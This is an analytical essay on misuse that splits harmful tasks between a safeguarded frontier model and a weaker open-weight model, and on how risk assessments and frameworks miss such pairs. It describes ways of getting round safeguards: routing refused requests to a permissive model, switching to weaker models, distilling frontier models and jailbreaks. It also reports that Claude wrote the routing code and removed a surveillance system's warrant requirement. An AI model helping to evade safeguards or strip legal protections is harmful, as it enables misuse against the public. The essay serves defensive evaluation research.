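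Strong safeguards can also lead people to use a weaker model from the same company. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan risky experiments on bird flu. Anthropic's biology filters blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest available. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, far less than a stronger model could have given.

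### The closest cases to a full split

Anthropic's report also describes an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Some of them worked on making a virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The platform's developer built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. One test failed if such a request reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this system, which the developer presented as a way to deal with excessive refusals.

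This is switching for any single request, but over a whole research project it could divide the work as a full split would, with Claude doing the acceptable parts and the other model doing the rest.

Two elements of a full split are missing. Anthropic doesn't say that the other model was open-weight or less capable than Claude. Claude's reported help with the virus research after Anthropic first banned the accounts was editorial, so Claude may not have done the difficult parts. Anthropic also doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm.

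In the other case, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system was designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards and write a dossier on any phone number without a court order. Claude, a frontier model, did the difficult engineering, but the system ran entirely on the agency's premises and used local AI models for the surveillance. It kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant's account.

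The main difference from the experiments is that Anthropic doesn't report a refusal as the reason for using local models. An intelligence agency has other reasons to avoid sending its data to an American company, so the case doesn't show that the consultant split the work to avoid refusals. Claude also did more than the harmless-looking parts of the work, since it removed the system's warrant requirement at the consultant's request. The case does show that a frontier model's help can remain useful after its developer cuts off access.

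In a similar arrangement, a Chinese defence researcher used Claude to help build software for choosing military targets and connected the software to a model running on an internal network. Anthropic again does not indicate that the local model took over work Claude had refused.

### Copying frontier models on a large scale

Kaunismaa and colleagues tested how training a weak model on a frontier model's answers could be misused. AI developers also do this kind of training for commercial reasons, on a far larger scale. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese developers of doing it with Claude without permission. It says Alibaba was behind more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 and used Claude's reasoning to train several versions of its Qwen models.

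The developers in these campaigns wanted better products, and Anthropic does not report that any of them intended to help criminals. But Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the improved models. If a developer releases the weights of one, a misuser gets a stronger model to use alongside a frontier model, or instead of one, without having to collect answers or train anything.

According to Anthropic's own research, a model trained this way can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. Its report gives no figures, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting such copying as dangerous. Kaunismaa and colleagues found much less benefit from training on answers in distant fields, although they used ordinary answers rather than the detailed reasoning that the Chinese developers collected.

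One campaign did target a hazardous skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.AI) tried to collect Claude Fable's solutions to hacking challenges as training material. Fable's safeguards made the results so poor that Zhipu gave up. Its staff then moved to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

### What the records can't show

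A company's threat report starts with its own users' activity. Investigators can add public posts, tips from other companies and evidence from victims, but in a full split, the only record of what the open-weight model did would be on the user's machine.

Outside security teams sometimes see that machine, which makes their evidence valuable, but they usually depend on attackers' mistakes. The groups that CrowdStrike studied had left their systems openly accessible, and Unit 42 found the hacker it studied through an accidental exposure. More careful attackers are less likely to appear in such reports.

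The available evidence can also overrepresent some models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers in the Talos study relied mostly on closed models. Talos had collected logs left by applications such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, so the study would find less use of models that people ran themselves. Anthropic says it chose cases that were notable and new rather than typical, so counting them wouldn't show how common each pattern is.

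The name of the model in a user's settings can be wrong. Anthropic found that DeepSeek and the Chinese developer Moonshot had passed some customers' requests to Claude without telling them. It also found a criminal group that sold access to "Claude" but connected buyers to a different model. An investigator who has only the user's side of a conversation may therefore attribute the answers to the wrong model.

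Splitting leaves the fewest traces when it works best. A developer may never notice someone who sends only ordinary programming questions, so the lack of a confirmed full split is weak evidence that nobody has carried one out.

These reports are also weak evidence that splitting wouldn't work. As long as hackers can get help by claiming to have permission, few of them need anything more complicated. In the period its report covers, Anthropic found only one malicious use of its Fable and Mythos models, a case of illicit copying. All its other cases involved models with weaker safeguards. If those easier options disappear, splitting tasks may become more attractive.

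Even a confirmed case of someone using two models wouldn't show that they needed both. That would require knowing how far they could have got with the open-weight model alone. The laboratory uplift figures are based on that comparison, but none of these reports includes it. At most, they give an investigator's judgement of how much faster or larger an operation became with AI, which doesn't show what a second model added.

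## Whether separate risk assessments mislead

Jones and colleagues conclude from their experiments that testing models individually is not enough to rule out misuse. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- Developers and outside evaluators judge a model's risk by testing it without other models.
- Some harmful tasks divide into hard parts that look harmless and easy parts that don't.
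- A person with harmful aims can use both a frontier model and a weak model.
- On such tasks, the two models together succeed more often than either does alone.
- Therefore, separate test results understate what that person can do.

Separate tests of two models can be accurate, but it is a mistake to infer from them that nobody can do the task using both together. The mistake is more serious if the two models can do much more together than either can alone, and if developers rely on that inference when they release a model.

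### What testing one model at a time leaves out

Frontier developers can reasonably defend testing models alone, because measuring what a model can do without its refusals shows roughly the most that a pair containing it could do. A small weak model mainly adds answers to requests that the frontier model would refuse, and Brown and colleagues found that dividing questions worked worse than asking a strong model directly when it didn't refuse. Split tasks would therefore hardly mislead a developer that based its decision on this helpful-only result. The result can understate what a pair could do if the other model also adds a skill, as Stable Diffusion did with editing, which OpenAI did not offer with DALL-E 3.

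But developers of the most capable models also count their safeguards as lowering the risk. Suppose a frontier model without safeguards would raise a person's chance of success by 40 percentage points, and its developer expects the safeguards to cut that gain by 95 percent, to 2 points. If the person can get half of the original gain by asking harmless-looking questions, at least 20 points remain, however well the safeguards block harmful questions.

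Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows how a developer arrives at this kind of credit. It sorts all the company's models into two groups. The weaker ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, have only basic protections, because Anthropic believes they would add little catastrophic risk even if an adversary had full access to them. The stronger ones, such as Claude Opus 4.6, have additional filters, which Anthropic relies on to keep the risk from known chemical and biological weapons very low.

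Anthropic lists eight ways someone might still get sustained help from a guarded model, including jailbreaks, theft of the model's weights and abuse of a trusted customer's access. Another is asking about seemingly harmless topics that inform the harmful work. Anthropic considers this unlikely to give significant uplift, because it designed the filters to limit such tactics, but it offers no measurements to support that judgment.

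Anthropic has far more evidence about jailbreaks than about task splitting. More than 100 people a month take part in a programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole subject. To qualify, they have to get informative answers to eight harmful biology questions that the filters should block. Someone splitting a task would never ask those questions, so the programme can't measure how much help that person would get.

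The argument from design has some merit, because a broad filter blocks harmless help along with harmful help. But in chemistry tests by Kaunismaa and colleagues, the harmless answers that such a filter allowed still improved the weak model.

A developer can also give its safeguards too much credit when they are not running everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later disclosed that these filters had not run on its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them did so inadequately. The February assessment relied on the filters during this period. Anyone who could use the unfiltered platforms had less need to split a task between models.

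### Is safety a property of a model?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, question the idea of declaring a model safe. They argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a use is harmful depends on its context, which the model often lacks. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email that asks the reader to click on a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the sender doesn't have to include in the prompt. The only way to ensure that a model never helps with phishing would be to have it refuse to write emails.

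In this example, the sender already has the harmful page, so no second model is involved. Jones and colleagues add a weak model that can supply the harmful part, which extends the problem to people who couldn't have made that part themselves.

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is important to train models to refuse to produce kinds of content that are objectionable however they are used, such as child sexual abuse material. They originally included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew the example because a model can't know whether the person shown has consented. A developer can still have its model refuse all nudity, which they consider a worthwhile trade-off. But as the image experiment showed, even a blanket refusal restricts only that model's outputs.

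Ability is more clearly a property of a model than safety is. If a model couldn't write a working program even with good examples and a capable partner, nobody could use it to write dangerous ones. A developer that releases a model because it is weak is roughly claiming this. The claim covers every context in which someone might use the model, but a test of the model alone covers only one. Llama 2 70B, for example, could do far more with Claude 3 Opus's programs than it could alone.

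Narayanan and Kapoor would probably not be satisfied with testing pairs of models, since that still assesses only models. They want most defences to be where people use the outputs. For example, an email scanner can catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They do think adversarial testing is useful as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and testing two models together could serve that purpose.

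### Tasks that divide and people who can use both models

Experiments show that some harmful tasks can be split, but nobody has a good estimate of how many. An evaluator mainly needs to know whether the few tasks that could do the most damage can be split. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of the questions a misuser would ask about biological weapons would concern ordinary bioengineering, so a model would have to refuse the whole subject to be sure of not helping. If they are right, much of the work looks harmless, but a split also requires the parts that look harmful to be easy enough for a weak model.

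People can currently get both kinds of model easily, although vetted access limits this in biology, chemistry and parts of cybersecurity. A cheaper hosted model could also be used as the weak model instead of a downloaded one, since publicly known jailbreaks, as Anthropic notes, get round the refusals of most current models that lack filters like its own.

### Books and jailbreaks as alternatives

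Combining two models doesn't always work better than using one alone. In the code experiment, Mixtral succeeded 25.3 percent of the time on its own with a single request and 24.3 percent of the time when it edited Claude 3 Haiku's programs. When a combination does work better, the frontier model's contribution matters only if the user had no equally good alternative to it.

Books are a possible alternative to a frontier model, since much of what it explains is in print. The textbook test by Kaunismaa and colleagues didn't involve a person looking things up, but a trial at Anthropic did. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with internet access but no Claude model scored 25 percent on average, and those with Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 percent. A model can therefore add a good deal to public information. But these participants could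 ask Claude anything, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have gained from harmless answers alone.

A jailbreak may also be easier than splitting a task. In the biology tests by Brown and colleagues, jailbreaking Gemini 2.5 Pro worked better than dividing the questions, but jailbreaking GPT-5 worked much worse.

If a jailbreak reliably works on a model, a competent assessment of that model alone should already give a bad result. The argument about pairs concerns models that do well in such an assessment, and jailbreaking those models is a poorer alternative to splitting tasks. Anthropic reported in February that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak for its filtered models since May 2025. Most of the universal jailbreaks its own testers found seemed to make the models' answers worse.

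### When an open-weight model needs no partner

A good enough open-weight model would make the frontier model unnecessary. By August 2026, the Singapore Consensus put the best closed models only several months ahead of the best open-weight ones.

Closed models may have no lead over open ones on some tasks. In the agent tests by Kothamasu and colleagues, Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 completed more of the divided tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Someone who could run GLM-5.3 would have had little reason to send steps of those tasks to either closed model.

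This limits how long any particular pair is worth using, but it doesn't make the tasks safer. A misuser would rather use one open-weight model for everything than divide the work between two models. New frontier models also keep making harder tasks possible, and for a while some of those will be beyond any open-weight model working alone. If open-weight models are six months behind, what a pair can do today is a rough guide to what an open-weight model may do alone in six months.

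Estimates of the gap compare the best models of each kind, so it is wider for someone who can run only a small model.

### From correct text to actual harm

Most of the experiments evaluated only the text, code or images produced, not whether someone could use them to carry out a crime. How much this matters depends on the harm. An explicit image requires no further steps, and a hacking script only has to be run against a real target, but a biological weapon requires much more work. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone would still have to obtain materials, grow cultures without killing them or becoming infected, and spread the result. In Anthropic's trial, every participant made critical mistakes, even with unrestricted help from Claude.

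Anthropic adds that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the skill needed to turn theory into practice. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. His case shows that the barrier sometimes fails, but a single case from chemistry can't show how often people without training would succeed, especially in biology.

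Doubts about practical skill apply to single models as much as to pairs. They are a reason to distrust estimates of how much harm AI will cause, but they don't support the inference that two models are safe in combination because each passed its own risk assessment.

### Which model added the risk?

A model's marginal risk depends on the order of release, because it is the risk that the model adds to those people already have. This focus on what a release adds makes the measure seem well suited to pairs. The table uses the success rates that Jones and colleagues report for producing flawed code: 3.3 percent for Llama 2 70B working alone in steps, 0 percent for Claude 3 Opus and 42.7 percent for both together. The calculation is not in their paper.

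| Order of release | Points added by Llama 2 70B | Points added by Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama first | 3.3 | 39.4 |
| Opus first | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| Average of both orders | 23.0 | 19.7 |

Whichever model is released second appears to add about 40 points, while the first looks almost harmless. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, so evaluators testing each model at release would have attributed nearly all the risk to Opus. They would have attributed it to Llama 2 if the release dates had been reversed.

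The average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, gives each model its own score plus half of the 39.4 points gained by combining them. Its advantage is that the shares add up to the pair's actual score of 42.7, whereas the two figures for coming second add up to 82.1. But splitting the joint gain equally is only a convention, and it doesn't show that Meta and Anthropic could have prevented the misuse equally easily. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a legal principle that assigns responsibility for a harm to the party that can avoid it most cheaply.

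When many similar models are available, marginal risk can instead understate the combined risk. The code experiment included five weak models and three Claude models. If a person could use all eight, the best pair would be Mistral 7B with Opus, which succeeded 49.7 percent of the time. The best pair would succeed 42.0 percent of the time without Opus and 42.7 percent without Mistral 7B. Removing any one of the other six models would not change the best success rate. Each model therefore seems to add less than 8 percentage points, although the eight together allow a success rate of nearly 50 percent. Every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total risk grew.

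### What current frameworks ask developers to test

In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recognise that a model's risk can change with the environment in which people use it, even if the model stays the same. The arrival of a better frontier model is one such change in environment. They also want developers to assume that someone will modify the model, and to consider modifications such as distillation and merging with other models.

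The framework calls for the developer to compare its model with other companies' models and check whether it offers anything that people can't already get. It doesn't require the developer to assess what people could do with the new model and an existing one together. People can do more with two models than with either alone, even when neither offers anything new by itself.

The rules for repeating tests have a similar gap. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests when a developer changes its own model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. Their list doesn't include another company's release of a frontier model, although they do suggest reviewing from time to time whether general progress has shifted the threshold for release.

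They reserve the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, and ask for only light measures for models well below it. This makes sense when people use each model on its own, but the weak models in the experiments, such as Qwen2.5-7B, generally belong in the lightly tested group.

Still, requiring a full assessment of every small model would probably achieve little. Many similar models are already available, so holding back one more would hardly affect what a misuser can do. A frontier developer can cover many of them at once by testing its own model in combination with a few typical small ones.

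Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it becomes uncertain how well safeguards work when models interact with other models and tools. The report makes no specific policy recommendations, so it sets no duty to test models in pairs. In response to the problem, it describes measures that strengthen society's defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works the same way no matter how many models a person has used.

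Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, which Bengio and colleagues call non-binding. As Tse and colleagues summarise it, the code requires providers of open models with systemic risk to evaluate them, test them adversarially and report serious incidents. An adversarial test could include a partner model. Under the code, anyone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or risk also becomes its new provider. That rule wouldn't apply to a person who only passes answers from one model to another, because they haven't changed either model.

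Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their products won't significantly increase the chance of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. This standard covers split tasks because it concerns the outcome, so a developer can't meet it just by showing that its model refuses harmful requests. OpenAI's threat model for GPT-6 Astra also includes permissible steps that a user combines across products. Both companies recognise the problem, but neither statement commits them to testing their models together with open-weight ones.

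Anthropic also assesses both marginal and absolute risk, but only the marginal assessment suits split tasks. Marginal risk is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, so it should include what Claude adds to an open-weight model. Absolute risk is what the world would face if all developers had models and practices like Anthropic's. Nobody would then publish model weights, so the weak open models usually used in split tasks would not exist.

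The company's second risk report, dated August 2026, keeps both measures but leaves cyberattacks out of its core threat models, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He finds the omission odd. Some of the clearest evidence that splitting tasks works comes from hacking competitions, where gpt-oss-120b solved tasks only with GPT-5.2's help.

### Designing a combined test

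Either developer could test a pair of models. A frontier developer can download the weak model, and the developer of an open-weight model can pay for ordinary access to a frontier one. But the number of pairs grows quickly. Ten frontier models and 50 weak ones make 500 pairs, and testers would also have to decide how to divide the tasks between the models.

A frontier developer could choose a few weak models to test with its own, according to who might use them. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and groups with resources like an AI developer's. A small model whose refusals someone else has removed would represent ordinary users, and the best open-weight model would represent the richest groups. Benchmark scores alone are a poor basis for the choice, since Mistral 7B was better at editing Opus's code than the larger Mixtral.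 The developer of an open-weight model would test it with several leading frontier models, with their safeguards in place because those are the versions misusers can reach.

The test also needs several comparisons.

| Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| People with books and the internet | What is possible without AI |
| Weak model alone, working in steps | What dividing the task achieves by itself |
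| Best open-weight model, alone or helping the weak one | What is possible without a frontier model |
| Weak model helped by the safeguarded frontier model | What splitting the task achieves |
| Frontier model without refusals | Roughly the most that splitting could achieve |

Suppose a weak model solves 20 of 100 logic puzzles alone, 45 with answers from the best open-weight model and 60 with answers from a frontier model. The frontier model adds 40 points to the weak model's score alone, but only 15 points to what people could achieve without any frontier model. The marginal risk is the 15-point gain. Most of the published experiments with weak partners measured something closer to the 40-point gain.

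Small differences are also hard to measure. Brown and colleagues used 50 biology questions, but if scores are near 50 percent, a test needs about 400 tasks per condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference. Using the same tasks in every condition reduces the number needed.

Evaluators would also have to check that the subtasks look harmless, for example by showing them to reviewers who don't know the overall goal. If the reviewers can guess the goal, a success may only mean that the frontier model's refusals are weak.

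Human trials are too expensive to run on every pair of models. Anthropic already reserves them for models below its frontier, where it is less obvious whether a model needs the stronger protections. Evaluators could use automated tests to find the most worrying pairs and run human trials only on those.

Jones and colleagues say that developers should keep testing for as long as a model is in use, because each new model creates many new combinations. It would be useful to test again when a much better frontier or open-weight model is released, or when someone finds a better way to divide tasks. A fixed schedule could be too slow. Anthropic, for example, planned to publish its risk reports every three to six months, and open-weight models can close much of their gap to the frontier in that time.

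If a warning comes after release, the developer of a closed model can still restrict some kinds of help, add monitoring or withdraw the model. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its developer should leave a safety margin for the better models that will appear later and could be used with it. After release, repeating the test is mainly useful to developers of closed models, who can still act on the results.

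Neither developer has much reason to look for dangerous combinations of models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company will readily search for bad answers that it can train its model not to give. It has less incentive to discover misuse that it can't prevent, because it would then have to admit that it knew of the risk when it released the model. Developers often can't prevent misuse that combines two models, since more refusal training won't help if the frontier model's answers were acceptable. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such testing.

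Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes procedures for outside review of the company's risk reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust that can request such a review had not requested one for the August report. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of Anthropic's assessment of that model, calls for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments.

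Outside evaluators can also test models from several companies without favouring any of them. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a related problem in ordinary AI products. One company may supply the model, another the filters and a third the finished application, and usually none of them can see how all the parts interact. The paper recommends auditing whole systems as well as individual models. An auditor can at least examine an ordinary product, but someone who splits a task for misuse builds the system in private, so evaluators have to guess what it looks like and build their own version.

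Whoever runs the test has to decide how much to publish. Defenders need to know which kinds of task have become easier, but naming the most effective pair of models and explaining how to divide the work between them would also help people trying to misuse them. Jones and colleagues told frontier developers about their findings and published only comparatively weak methods.
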